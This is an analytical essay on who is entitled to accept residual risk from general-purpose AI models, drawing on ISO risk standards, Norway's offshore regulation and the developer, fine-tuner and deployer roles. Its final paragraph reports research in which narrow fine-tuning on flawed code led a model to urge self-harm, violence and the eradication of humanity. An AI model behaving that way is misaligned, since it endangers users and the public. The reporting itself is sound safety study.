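# Who is entitled to accept the residual risk of a general-purpose AI model

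## What residual risk, risk acceptance and risk owner mean

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies can build it into many different products. Releasing one always carries some risk, because no set of safeguards stops every misuse or malfunction. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Risk acceptance is an informed decision to take that risk. Management standards usually give this decision to a "risk owner", a role that ISO and others designed for organisations managing their own affairs.

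Suppose a company tests a new model and finds that it gives real help to people who write malicious software. The company trains the model to refuse such requests, adds a filter that screens its answers, and runs the tests again. About one determined attempt in two hundred still succeeds. Another three months of work might halve that rate, but would probably make the model refuse more requests from honest security engineers. Someone now has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model.

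The company in this example is the developer, the organisation that trains the original model. A fine-tuner trains the model further, which changes its behaviour, perhaps including which requests it refuses. A deployer, such as a bank with a customer-service chatbot, uses the model or a product based on it. The affected outsider has no dealings with any of them. It might be a hospital whose records a criminal encrypts using software written with the model's help.

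The terms "residual risk", "risk acceptance" and "risk owner" predate general-purpose AI models. They come mostly from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), its counterpart for electrical and electronic technology. Organisations adopt their standards voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to.

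### From criteria to monitoring

ISO's guidelines *Risk management* (2018), better known as ISO 31000, describe the general process for organisations that want to manage the risks they face. They define risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and that effect can be good or bad. The guidelines present the steps in order, but in practice organisations go through them several times.

An organisation first sets its risk criteria. ISO (2018) advises it to specify how much risk it may take, and of what type, relative to its objectives. It should also decide how to measure likelihood and consequences, and how to account for risks that occur together or in sequence. Acceptance criteria are the criteria that define, in advance, when a risk is acceptable. The developer in the example might have written down before testing that it would release the model only if fewer than one in a hundred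 determined attempts succeeded.

Writing the criteria early means setting them before anyone knows the result. Once a company has announced a launch date and has a test score, many scores start to look tolerable. ISO offers only weak protection against this. It describes criteria as dynamic and advises organisations to amend them if necessary, without restricting who may do so or when. A developer that loosened its threshold in the week after a bad test could still claim to be following the guidelines.

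The next step is assessment, which ISO divides into identification, analysis and evaluation. In identification, the organisation finds and describes the risks, including those whose sources it does not control. In analysis, it estimates their likelihood and consequences, taking into account how well existing safeguards work and how confident it is in the estimates. ISO acknowledges that highly uncertain events are hard to quantify, which can be a problem when the consequences are severe, and recommends combining techniques for such events. In evaluation, the organisation compares the estimates with the criteria.

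If the comparison shows that the risk is unacceptable, the organisation treats it. ISO's meaning of "treatment" is broader than the everyday one. An organisation can avoid the risk by not starting the activity or by stopping it, remove the source, change the likelihood or consequences, share the risk with somebody else, or retain it by informed decision. It can also increase the risk to pursue an opportunity.

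After treating a risk, the organisation estimates it again because, according to ISO, even a carefully designed treatment may not have the expected effect and can introduce new risks. In the malware example, the second round of tests is this re-estimate. A developer that assumed the risk was lower just because the filter existed would have skipped those tests.

Then somebody decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, ISO advises treating it further, which can mean cancelling the release, since avoidance counts as a treatment. But the guidelines don't require an organisation to stop. Where no available option reduces a risk enough, ISO advises the organisation to record the risk and keep it under ongoing review. A company could follow that advice fully while continuing to take a risk that fails the company's own criteria.

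Monitoring is the last step and has no end date. The organisation checks whether its safeguards still work and whether circumstances have changed, and it reopens the decision if they have. This assumes that the organisation can still act on what it learns. A developer that has published a model's trained parameters for anyone to download can keep monitoring the model but cannot take it back.

### Accepting, reducing, sharing and being liable

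ISO's 2009 vocabulary, Guide 73, defines residual risk as "risk remaining after risk treatment" and risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". ISO/IEC 27005, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), a guide to managing security risks, reprints both definitions with small changes to their notes.

These two definitions do not fully fit together. According to a note in ISO/IEC 27005, residual risk can contain unidentified risk, and nobody can make an informed decision about a particular risk that nobody has identified. So when an executive signs for "the residual risk" of a product, she accepts only the part that her staff have found and described, and the organisation is exposed to the rest without anyone having accepted it. The rest may be small for a payroll server, but it may well be the larger part for a model that can do many different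 tasks and whose users keep finding new ones.

Accepting a risk can be confused with reducing it, but acceptance doesn't change the risk's likelihood or consequences. If one determined attempt in two hundred succeeds before someone signs the acceptance, the same proportion will succeed afterwards.

Sharing a risk changes who bears some of the cost, and ISO gives contracts and insurance as examples. Business people often call this "transfer", but ISO's word is more accurate, because the party that buys the insurance normally still bears part of the loss and carries on the whole activity. If the developer insures itself against claims over malicious software, an insurer will pay some of the bills, but the hospital is as likely to lose its records as before. ISO nevertheless lists sharing as a treatment alongside removing the source of the risk, so it is worth asking whether the treatment of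 a risk made the harm less likely or only arranged who would pay for it.

Liability is a legal duty to answer for harm, usually by paying for it. Legislators and courts decide who has it, and contracts can move some of it between the parties who sign them. It does not depend on whether anyone accepted the risk. A company can be liable for a defect it never noticed and so never accepted. It can also knowingly accept a risk and owe nothing when the harm occurs, because the law gives the victim no claim or the victim cannot prove the cause. In the standards, accepting a risk means only deciding to proceed, and does not include a promise to pay for the consequences.

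### The risk owner

Guide 73 defines a risk owner as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage a risk". ISO copied the definition into the first edition of ISO 31000 in 2009. In the 2018 revision, ISO cut the list of definitions to eight terms and dropped "risk owner". It kept the idea in clause 5.4.3, which advises top management and oversight bodies to identify "individuals who have the accountability and authority to manage risk", with the words "risk owners" in brackets.

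The difference between the two wordings matters for AI companies. Under Guide 73, a whole company can own a risk, whereas clause 5.4.3 is about individuals chosen by the organisation's own leaders. A risk owner under clause 5.4.3 therefore gets their authority from the organisation, and on the face of it that authority extends no further than the organisation's own. Clause 5.4.3 does not cover how far the organisation's authority extends when the harm falls on outsiders.

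The vocabulary is currently untidy. ISO now has a separate dictionary, *Risk management* (2022), or ISO 31073, and asks users to prefer its definitions for "risks faced by organizations". The security standards used to rely on another dictionary, ISO/IEC 27000. In July 2026 ISO and IEC issued a new edition, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), and announced in the foreword that it is "no longer a terminology document", although the main security standard still refers readers to it for terms. ISO is also preparing a third edition of ISO 31000. The comment period on the committee draft of that edition, ISO's *Risk management*, closed on 1 March 2026, so the wording of clause 5.4.3 may change. For now, the Guide 73 definition is the clearest available.

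A risk owner has to answer for the outcome (accountability) and so needs to be able to change it (authority), by spending money, ordering a fix or stopping the activity.

A safety manager may have to answer for misuse of the model without being able to delay its launch. The launch then goes ahead whether or not she accepts the risk, so her signature carries no information, and after an accident she is a convenient person to blame. She also has a motive to exaggerate every risk, because she loses nothing by being cautious.

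A head of product might have the authority to order a launch and a bonus that depends on the launch date, while another department answers for misuse. Even if he isn't reckless, he will tend to read ambiguous test results generously, and no one will ask him about it later.

Joining the two halves in one person partly corrects both distortions. It does not give that person knowledge of the risk, which the definition of acceptance requires ("informed") and the definition of a risk owner leaves out. Neither definition requires the owner to suffer if things go wrong. This hardly matters in a firm that risks its own money, since the firm takes the loss.

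### Who signs under ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001

ISO 31000 is advice, but an organisation that claims conformity with ISO/IEC 27001, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2022), the main security standard, must meet all its requirements. Clause 6.1.2 requires the organisation to establish acceptance criteria, identify its security risks and identify the owner of each. Repeated risk assessments must also give consistent and comparable results, which makes it harder to choose whichever estimate is most convenient.

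Clause 6.1.3 covers risk treatment. The organisation chooses its treatment options, determines which controls (safeguards) it needs, and checks them against a reference list to make sure it hasn't missed any. It writes a statement that justifies including each chosen control and leaving out any others on the list, and it draws up a treatment plan. Under point (f), it must then get the risk owners to approve the plan and accept the residual risks.

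Approving a risk treatment plan and accepting the residual risk are separate acts, and the guidance in ISO/IEC 27005 has a separate heading for each. A risk owner can agree that a plan is the best one available and still refuse to accept the risk that remains. The organisation identifies risk owners during assessment, before anyone knows how much risk will remain, so it cannot easily choose an owner afterwards for their willingness to accept it.

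Clause 6.1.3 does not limit the risk an owner may accept, because each organisation writes its own criteria. It also does not require the owner to be independent of the project. ISO/IEC 27001 does, however, require organisations to choose auditors in a way that ensures objectivity and impartiality. The nearest equivalent for risk owners is an item on the reference list about separating conflicting duties, and an organisation may omit that item if it justifies doing so.

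ISO/IEC 42001, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology* (2024) reproduces without changes, is a newer standard for organisations that provide or use AI products. It covers a wider range of harm, requiring an organisation to assess potential consequences for itself, for individuals and for societies. The organisation must also carry out an impact assessment that covers foreseeable misuse, and consider the results when it assesses risk.

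The sign-off, however, stays inside the organisation. Clause 6.1.3 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires the organisation to obtain approval "from the designated management" for the treatment plan and for acceptance of the residual AI risks. The clause does not mention risk owners, who accept the residual risks themselves under ISO/IEC 27001. Neither "risk owner" nor "designated management" is among ISO/IEC 42001's own twenty-six definitions. Because the clause has management approve the acceptance, it leaves room for a project team to accept the risk and a manager to countersign.

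The change has some merit. In a security department, different people can own different risks because one runs the payroll server and another runs the website. A model is harder to divide, because the same trained parameters carry the malware risk, the privacy risk and all the others, and the release is one decision. A single management body that can withhold the model is probably a more realistic holder of authority than several owners who each hold part of the risk and have no power over the release.

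The drawback is that the clause no longer ties authority to accountability. Elsewhere, the standard requires top management to make sure that relevant roles come with responsibilities and authorities, and a careful company could use that requirement to restore the link. But a company could also designate a committee whose members are not individually accountable for anything and still conform to the wording of clause 6.1.3. The EU's guidance for the most capable models has its own version of the role, called systemic risk ownership.

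### An ordinary risk, as far as the signature

An invented case from information security illustrates these terms without the difficulties peculiar to AI. A payroll company sends its clients' salary files through an old server whose supplier no longer issues security updates. Replacing the server will take nine months. Under the company's acceptance criteria, a head of department may accept an expected loss of up to €50,000 a year if no single incident would cost more than €1 million. The board decides whether to accept anything larger.

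The company's security engineers put the chance of a break-in at 10 per cent a year and the cost at €2 million. The expected loss is 0.10 × €2,000,000 = €200,000 a year, and the risk fails both tests. The engineers propose allowing connections only from clients' own networks and deleting files after thirty days instead of five years. After trying out the restrictions, they put the chance at 2 per cent a year. They put the cost at €900,000 because the server holds fewer files to steal. The expected loss is now 0.02 × €900,000 = €18,000 a year, which passes.

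The company also buys insurance that pays everything above the first €300,000. This lowers its own expected loss again, to 0.02 × €300,000 = €6,000 a year, but the chance that strangers will read the salary files stays at 2 per cent.

The head of payroll operations owns this risk because she has the budget, can switch the server off, and answers to the chief executive for what happens on it. The chief engineer understands the risk better, but he cannot stop the payroll run, so his signature would only be a technical opinion. In February she signs a page with the server's name, the risk estimates before and after treatment, the plan and its deadlines, and a review date.

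Her signature authorises the server to keep running and commits her department to the plan. It also records that a named person made the decision knowing the estimate. ISO/IEC 27001 requires organisations to keep records of risk treatment, and an auditor can later check whether the department deleted the old files.

The estimates may still be wrong after she signs. If the restrictions turn out to be useless and the chance of a break-in is still 10 per cent, the expected loss is 0.10 × €900,000 = €90,000 a year, and she has unknowingly accepted a risk above her own limit. Her acceptance is also temporary, because under clause 8.2 of the standard the company must reassess the risk at planned intervals and whenever significant changes occur. If somebody publishes a working attack on that type of server in June, the page she signed in February no longer describes the current risk, and she has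 to decide again or send the matter to the board.

The company's contracts and data protection law determine what it would owe after a break-in. The signed page does not settle this, and might count against the company because it proves that the company knew about the risk. The people whose salaries and bank details are on the server work for the company's clients, and none of them signed anything. The €900,000 estimate covers what a break-in would cost the payroll company, so it includes these employees' losses only to the extent that the company expects to have to pay for them.

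## Why a company's acceptance does not settle risk to outsiders

The payroll company counted the losses of its clients' employees only where it expected to pay for them, and ISO 31000 allows this. The guidelines are about "managing risk faced by organizations", and they define their central terms in relation to the organisation. For instance, ISO defines a consequence as the outcome of an event that affects objectives, meaning the organisation's objectives. If a criminal uses a model to encrypt a hospital's records and this does not affect the developer's objectives, then on a literal reading of ISO 31000 the developer has no consequence to record.

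A company can choose to count harm to outsiders among its risks. ISO puts no limit on what an objective may be, and its 2009 edition gave health and safety and environmental goals as examples. If a developer's objectives include keeping patients safe from misuse of its model, then a danger to the hospital is a risk in ISO's sense. But the developer's leaders choose the objectives and decide how much weight to give patient safety against revenue.

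The risk owner in ISO 31000 therefore owns a risk to the organisation, and by accepting it she decides whether the organisation will accept what may happen to it. Her employer cannot give her the authority to decide whether the hospital should accept what may happen to the hospital.

ISO's term "stakeholder" covers anyone a decision can affect, including outsiders, and ISO advises organisations to involve stakeholders and consider their views. A note in the 2009 edition described consultation as working "through influence rather than power" and as "an input to decision making, not joint decision making". ISO dropped the note in 2018. Under the current text, people who take part in a consultation can expect their feedback to "contribute to and shape decisions", but they still have no vote or veto.

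### Risk as harm

ISO and IEC define risk differently for product safety. Their *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51 and written mainly for committees that draft safety standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The definition doesn't mention anyone's objectives, so a danger to the hospital's patients is a risk whether or not the developer cares about it.

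Insurance, which ISO 31000 counts as a treatment, does not change a risk in this sense. The standard for accepting risk also differs. ISO/IEC define tolerable risk, their synonym for acceptable risk, as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". A company that writes its own acceptance criteria under ISO 31000 has no such reference point.

Guide 51 does not specify who finds out what society's values are. It also lists other considerations, including cost effectiveness and the balance between absolute safety and what is achievable. Sometimes the committee that writes a product standard assesses the risk, but when the manufacturer does, it may end up deciding on society's behalf which risks are tolerable. Its definition of harm is also narrow for AI, since it probably leaves out a leaked medical history or a manipulated election.

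ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management, falls between the two. The text that the Bureau of Indian Standards republished defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty", without the words "on objectives", and a note allows an organisation to adopt the Guide 51 definition. The standard requires an impact assessment that covers individuals and societies, whatever the organisation's objectives. But the organisation need only consider the results in its risk assessment, where clause 6.1.2 requires it to identify risks that "aid or prevent achieving its AI objectives". The organisation also decides which requirements of interested parties its management system will address.

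The organisation's designated management then still decides whether to accept the risk. A developer could thoroughly and honestly assess how its model might affect a society, and the managers who want to sell the model could then decide that the risk to that society is acceptable.

### A safeguard that the firm declines

Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm. The expected loss is 1/10,000 × $1 trillion = $100 million a year. The firm that released the model would lose everything it has in the catastrophe, $50 billion, so its own expected loss is 1/10,000 × $50 billion = $5 million a year. The other $95 million is externalised risk, which one party creates and others bear.

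A safeguard that costs the firm $20 million a year would halve the chance of the catastrophe. This would reduce society's expected losses by $50 million a year, including $2.5 million for the firm. Society as a whole would be $30 million a year better off with the safeguard, but the firm would be $17.5 million a year worse off, so the firm declines it.

This can happen even when everyone at the firm is careful and honest. The risk owner may understand the catastrophe, compare $20 million with $2.5 million, and accept the risk. If the firm's criteria allow an expected loss of up to $10 million a year, the risk meets them without the safeguard, and an auditor who checks the decision against those criteria will find nothing wrong.

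On these figures, the safeguard would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $400 billion to lose, since halving the chance would then save it 1/20,000 × $400 billion = $20 million a year. Larger firms therefore have reason to buy more safety, but once the harm is large enough to ruin a firm, any further harm adds nothing to the firm's own loss. Suppose a second safeguard left the chance at 1 in 10,000 but limited the harm to $100 billion. It would save society 1/10,000 × $900 billion = $90 million a year, but it would save the firm with $50 billion nothing, because $100 billion of harm would still ruin it.

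The example assumes the catastrophe would cost the firm everything it has. That depends largely on liability law, which can make a firm pay for some of the losses it causes outsiders. A firm that expected not to pay would have even less reason to buy the safeguard.

The example also leaves out the model's benefits to outsiders, which can count against the safeguard. If the safeguard made the model refuse a good deal of useful medical research, it would cost society more than $20 million a year, and if that cost rose above $50 million, society would be better off without the safeguard. The firm cannot tell which case it is in from its own figures, because they leave out both outsiders' losses and the benefits outsiders get without paying.

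### The argument that authorities should set the limit

*Why risk acceptance criteria need to be defined by the authorities* (Abrahamsen and Aven, 2012) makes a similar case about the offshore oil and gas industry. It uses expected utility theory, in which a decision-maker scores each possible outcome by how good or bad it is, multiplies each score by the outcome's probability, and chooses the option with the highest total. The example above is a crude version that uses dollars as the scores.

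If acceptance criteria are absolute, a company that fails one must take safety measures. A company that already chooses its best option has little to gain from binding itself to such a criterion. A loose criterion never rules out the option it wanted, whereas a strict one sometimes forces it into an option it considers worse. The company will therefore write a loose criterion. *Bruk av risikoakseptkriterier* ("Use of risk acceptance criteria"), a report by Abrahamsen, Aven and colleagues (2020) for Norway's petroleum safety regulator, states that weak criteria are the right choice from a business perspective.

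Society often loses more in an accident than the company does, so it will often want a stricter limit. Abrahamsen and Aven conclude that acceptance criteria written by industry would not in general serve the interest of society as a whole. They argue that authorities should write any such criteria, as UK authorities do, but their conclusion is also compatible with having no criteria.

The argument depends on a company looking after its own interests and bearing only part of the loss, so it is much weaker for a payroll server, where nearly all the damage falls on the owner. A company might also want a strict criterion. Abrahamsen and colleagues mention that clear limits can simplify decisions, make them consistent, and keep managers from giving up safety for short-term gains. A board that does not trust its product managers might value that, but it would still set the limit by what the company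 stands to lose. This reasoning does not address whether outsiders have consented to the risk, or whether a public authority may accept it for them.

### Norway's rule and its review

The 2012 paper criticized a Norwegian rule that remains in force. Havtil, the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (formerly the Petroleum Safety Authority), requires operators to set their own acceptance criteria, which are upper limits on acceptable risk, under *§ 9 Acceptance criteria for major accident risk and environmental risk*. The criteria must cover personnel, the loss of main safety functions, acute pollution and "damage to third party", so an oil company sets the limit on the risk it imposes on outsiders.

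This arrangement follows from what Norwegians call the internal control principle, which makes the operator fully responsible for identifying and controlling its hazards. A typical criterion, from Abrahamsen and colleagues, is that the estimated fatal accident rate must not exceed 10 expected deaths per 100 million hours.

Operators may not use a risk calculation to set aside specific safety requirements, and Havtil expects them always to consider reducing risk further, even when the risk is within the operators' own limits. The authorities also set some criteria, notably a one-in-ten-thousand criterion for the design of facilities.

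The regulator also has doubts about how well this works. When it commissioned the 2020 report, it observed that many risk analyses compare a facility with criteria it meets by a wide margin. Analysts spend their effort on this "trivial" verification when they could be comparing designs or looking for improvements. Abrahamsen and colleagues agree that most of the criteria are trivial to meet. Their theory predicts this, but easily met criteria don't prove that the limits are too loose, since a very safe platform would also easily meet a strict limit. Still, a limit that operators rarely come near gives outsiders little protection.

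Norway's experience also suggests that a better definition of risk is not enough. The Maritime Executive's *Norway's Offshore Regulator Redefines Risk* reports that the regulator defines risk as the consequences of the activities, with associated uncertainty. Like Guide 51's definition, this one includes harm to outsiders whether or not it affects the company's objectives, but the operator still sets the limit on acceptable risk.

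Two of the six authors of the 2020 report were the critics from 2012. The report describes three possible regimes:

- The regulations would stop requiring acceptance criteria and would set out general principles of risk management.
- The authorities would write some criteria, and companies could add others if they wished.
- The present rule would stay, with improvements. Companies might have to justify the limits they choose, and the authorities would review which criteria they should write themselves, partly because accidents can cost society more than they cost companies.

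The paper describes the last of these as the most interesting in practice but does not recommend it outright. It says that the choice depends on value judgements and that the authorities would have to make it.

The consultancy Preventor then wrote a report on its own initiative, *Bør Petroleumstilsynet endre sine krav til toleransegrenser for risiko* ("Should the regulator change its requirements for risk limits", 2021). *Risikoakseptkriterier* (2023), by Proactima, the consultancy that had managed the 2020 study, set out the advantages and disadvantages of four approaches from the earlier reports. Three are the regimes above, and the fourth would put more extensive requirements in the regulations. *The regulation of the future without risk acceptance criteria*, a presentation by Ersdal, a member of the regulator's staff, describes a version in which the authorities prescribe criteria and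 keep making them stricter. In its summary of the 2023 report, Havtil notes only that every approach has positive and negative aspects.

The rule has so far remained in place despite all this. On 25 June 2026 the regulator, Havtil, sent out a consultation on changes to its safety regulations, *Høring av endringer i HMS-regelverket for petroleumsvirksomheten* (2026). The proposed amendments to the regulations that contain section 9 deal with digital security, diving, and reports on pollution and the closing of fields, and would leave section 9 unchanged.

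### Would an authority do better?

Defenders of the Norwegian rule can reply that operators know their hazards best. *Revidert NORSOK Z-013* (Heide, 2024), a presentation by an official at the regulator, explains that the regulations specify the level of safety to achieve but not the method. Companies can therefore choose their own solutions and remain responsible for safety, and detailed rules do not hold back new technology.

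This is a good reason to let an operator choose its own valves and fire walls, but a much weaker reason to let it set the limit on risk to third parties. An engineer can know exactly how likely a blowout is without knowing how much of that risk a fishing town should have to bear. If the regulations are supposed to specify the level of safety, as Heide explains, then it seems the authorities should set the limit for outsiders.

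The reply is stronger when it concerns the consequences of a strict limit. An authority that wants a strict criterion has to know its effects, such as which projects it would stop, and the people who know this mostly work for the operators. Abrahamsen and colleagues accept the point. They argue that an authority also has to balance safety against other concerns, and that it will have to avoid an ambitious criterion if it cannot foresee the consequences, which again results in a weak one. This partly retracts the 2012 conclusion, because an authority may care about the right losses and still set a limit no stricter than the company would have set.

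A regulator's limit on one risk can also draw a company's attention away from others. Abrahamsen and colleagues consider whether companies would focus too much on the risks that have official criteria, and conclude that the choice of criteria could affect how companies spend their money. A company with a limited budget might even cut other safety work to get under the limit and become less safe overall. Abrahamsen and colleagues add that a company with good risk management will attend to its largest risks anyway. The worry seems more serious for a general-purpose model because it could cause so many kinds of harm. If the law limited only the help a model could give with malicious software, its developer would have a reason to assign its best engineers to that risk.

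Limits that companies write for themselves can also become targets. Once a platform meets a criterion, nobody has a reason under that criterion to make the platform safer, whoever wrote the criterion. So this objection counts more against fixed criteria in general than against having authorities set them.

Fixed criteria may be the wrong tool. *Use of risk acceptance criteria in Norwegian offshore industry* (Hokstad, Vatn and colleagues, 2004) discussed the dilemmas of tying risk analyses to acceptance criteria, after Norwegian companies had used such analyses for more than two decades. The main difficulty is that a numerical limit is only as good as the estimate analysts compare with it. Ersdal calls knowledge strong if different teams get the same result using whatever methods and data they like, and of medium strength if they agree only when somebody prescribes the methods and data. Where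 knowledge is weak, as with prototypes and unproven methods, an analysis can give insight into the risks and help to compare alternatives, but its numbers cannot justify a decision on their own.

A new general-purpose model would probably fail this test for its worst harms. The example assumed a figure of 1 in 10,000, but three teams estimating the real figure for a new model might well differ by a factor of a hundred. For such cases, Abrahamsen and colleagues advise improving knowledge of the risk and making the system robust enough to withstand surprises. That seems sensible for AI as well, but somebody still has to decide whether the model is robust enough to release, and without a number, outsiders will find it harder to see how much their safety counted in the decision.

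The usual alternative to a fixed limit is to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Under this principle, a company adopts a safety measure unless its cost is unreasonably out of proportion to its benefit. Aven and Vinnem (2005), in *On the use of risk acceptance criteria*, proposed an approach for the offshore industry that was closer to ALARP. Fifteen years later, Abrahamsen and colleagues reported that the principle was hard to apply in practice. It depends on somebody having a motive to propose safety measures, and companies often use ordinary cost-benefit calculations to judge whether a cost is out of proportion.

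The invented safeguard costs $20 million a year and prevents $50 million of expected harm, so under ALARP the firm should adopt it. But if the firm counts only its own losses, the benefit is $2.5 million. The cost is then eight times the benefit, and the firm can call it disproportionate.

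## How knowledge, control and exposure divide among developer, fine-tuner and deployer

The firm that declined the safeguard knew the estimate, could have bought the safeguard, could have withdrawn the model, and had $50 billion to lose. If one company trains a model, another fine-tunes it and a third offers it to the public, there may be no company in that position. Four questions help to show what each of them lacks:

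- What can it know about the risk?
- What can it change?
- Can it stop the activity?
- Does it bear the harm?

Knowledge matters because accepting a risk is an informed decision. A risk owner's authority includes both changing the system and stopping it, but a company often has only one of these powers. A hospital, for example, can switch off a chatbot that it cannot retrain. A company that bears none of the harm has less reason to look for the risk and more reason to accept it.

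*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) allocates legal duties by a similar set of principles: control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Under the benefit principle, whoever profits from AI should help pay to make it safer. This is a good reason to give a company duties, but profit is a poor basis for letting it decide how much risk is acceptable, and it is more useful to consider who would be harmed.

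### A hospital's chatbot

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model and tests it for severe misuse. A software firm fine-tunes the model on 20,000 replies that clinicians wrote to patients, and sells the result to hospitals. One hospital uses it to answer recently discharged surgical patients' questions about painkillers, wound care and when to call a doctor. The developer runs the fine-tuned model on its own servers, and the hospital reaches it through the software firm's product. The hospital is the deployer here, though it was an outsider in earlier examples. The outsiders are now its patients and the general public.

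| Residual risk | Who can know about it | Who can change it | Who can stop it | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer to a patient | Hospital, from case reviews; software firm, from medical tests | Software firm, by retraining; hospital, by limiting the questions or adding human checks | Hospital, by switching off the chatbot | The patient; the hospital through claims and lost trust |
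| Leak of hospital data | Each company, for its own systems | Each company, for its own systems; hospital, by sending less data | Hospital, for future data; nobody, for data already copied | Patients; the hospital in part |
| Safeguards weakened by fine-tuning | Software firm or developer, if either repeats the misuse tests on the new model | Software firm, by changing the training; developer, by screening it | Developer or software firm, by withdrawing the fine-tuned model | Patients and the public |
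| Misuse for mass harm | Developer, in part | Developer | Developer, for copies it runs | The public |
| Theft of the weights | Developer | Developer | Nobody, after the theft | Developer, as a lost trade secret; the public, if the thief misuses the model |

The hospital is fairly well placed to judge the risk of wrong answers. If its staff find a dangerous error in 1 of every 2,000 answers, it can have a nurse check every answer about doses, or limit the chatbot to wound care. Teichmann points out that a hospital can validate an AI tool on its own patients' data, which the model's maker cannot do for every customer. The hospital still needs the software firm to explain what the fine-tuning changed. A wrong dose injures the patient rather than the hospital, though hospitals already make decisions about drugs and equipment that expose patients to risk.

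Data leaks are harder to judge because patients' messages pass through three companies' systems and each company can inspect only its own, so the hospital relies on the other two for most of what it knows about leaks. The fine-tuned model may also repeat parts of the clinicians' replies, and the software firm can best test for that because it has the originals.

The weakened safeguards are the easiest risk to miss. The developer tested the original model for misuse, the software firm tested medical answers, and the hospital tried the questions its patients ask. Each set of tests was sensible, but nobody repeated the misuse tests on the fine-tuned model.

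The hospital can contribute almost nothing to an assessment of mass harm, because its staff can't tell whether the underlying model would help somebody make a biological weapon, and the dangerous users are mostly other companies' customers. The developer knows more, but its knowledge is also incomplete. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that methods for anticipating misuse are immature, particularly because a model's capabilities depend on the prompts, tools and products around it, and that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

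Only the developer knows how well it guards the model's weights, or trained parameters. It has a commercial reason to guard them, but their value as a trade secret has no particular relation to the damage a thief could do with them.

### Which controls each form of access removes

Most of the developer's entries in the table depend on the developer running the model. When customers use the model through an interface, they send text to the developer's servers and get text back, so the developer can keep records, screen requests and answers, suspend an account, and replace a faulty model for everybody at once. Customers can still adapt the model a good deal. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) places the methods on a scale, with written instructions, settings and documents for the model to consult at the low end, fine-tuning further up, and distillation, which means training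 a smaller model to imitate a larger one, at the top.

The hospital knows least about the model when it has only interface access. It cannot inspect the model, and if the developer replaces it, the hospital may face a different risk from the one it accepted. The developer keeps most of its control over the model but has limited knowledge of the product, and may not know, for example, that a nurse no longer checks the answers.

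In hosted fine-tuning, which the software firm used, the customer supplies examples and the developer trains the model on its own computers. The developer can still screen and record use, suspend access and refuse suspicious training data, but it can no longer be sure that its own tests describe the model people are using. The software firm can change the model's behaviour but sees only part of the results. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that closed services such as OpenAI's do not give customers checkpoints, the intermediate versions saved during training. Checkpoints can help a fine-tuner find when a model begins to go wrong.

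After an open-weight release, the developer has almost no control over the model beyond the measures it took before publication. People who download the model can run it without the developer's filters, keep no records, and go on using a version that the developer has since corrected. A licence can forbid some uses but cannot technically prevent them.

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, recently made such a release. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced the model in October 2026, available first through the company's own apps and interface, and promised the full weights by 4 November. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November that the weights were on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the company had beforehand removed material related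 to cyberattacks from the training, so that the model would not push the limits of what freely available models can do.

Moonshot measured the effect with its own test, in which models try to exploit flaws in real software. Constantin reports that a version trained on the material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks, the released model 81 per cent, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, 33.3 per cent. British and American government institutes had jointly tested K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3's safeguards did not block offensive cyber work. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, the institutes judged that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, once somebody directed it and gave it initial access to the network.

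Removing the material was a sensible precaution and probably a more durable one than a filter, which a user can leave out. But it lowered the score by less than ten points, and the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as K3. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7 per cent, so Kimi K3.1 Pro does meet the aim of not extending what is freely available. But using that aim as an acceptance criterion lets the least cautious developer set the level for the others.

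Before Moonshot published the weights, it could have changed or withdrawn the model if it discovered a problem, but now it can only publish a warning. Hosting companies may still have some control, because a model with about three trillion parameters is too large for most hospitals to run. Hospitals would rent it from a host that can keep records and suspend customers. This does little to stop a malicious user, who can choose a lax host or, with enough money, buy the hardware.

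With open weights, the hospital can keep patients' messages on its own machines, use one version for as long as it likes, and let outside experts examine the model. This may well make the risks of a wrong answer and a data leak easier to manage, but the developer, the only party that could have stopped mass misuse, can no longer do so.

Teichmann explains that the EU's AI Act relaxes some duties for open models because the developer has given up direct control over later use, and the burden shifts to whoever deploys the model. The developer chose to give up that control, however, and publication was the last moment at which anyone could have stopped all the later uses together. Although it cannot be expected to supervise copies it cannot see, a developer that publishes weights accepts the risk of those uses in advance, with less information than it would have had if it had kept the model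 on its own servers.

A thief who copies the weights gets the same freedom as someone who downloads an open model, without the developer having removed anything first.

### What a narrow fine-tune can change

The software firm wanted better answers about surgery and had no reason to think it was changing anything else, but a narrow change can have much wider effects. In *Emergent misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. When they asked it about other subjects, the model, among other things, told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to get money quickly, and advocated eradicating humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026).

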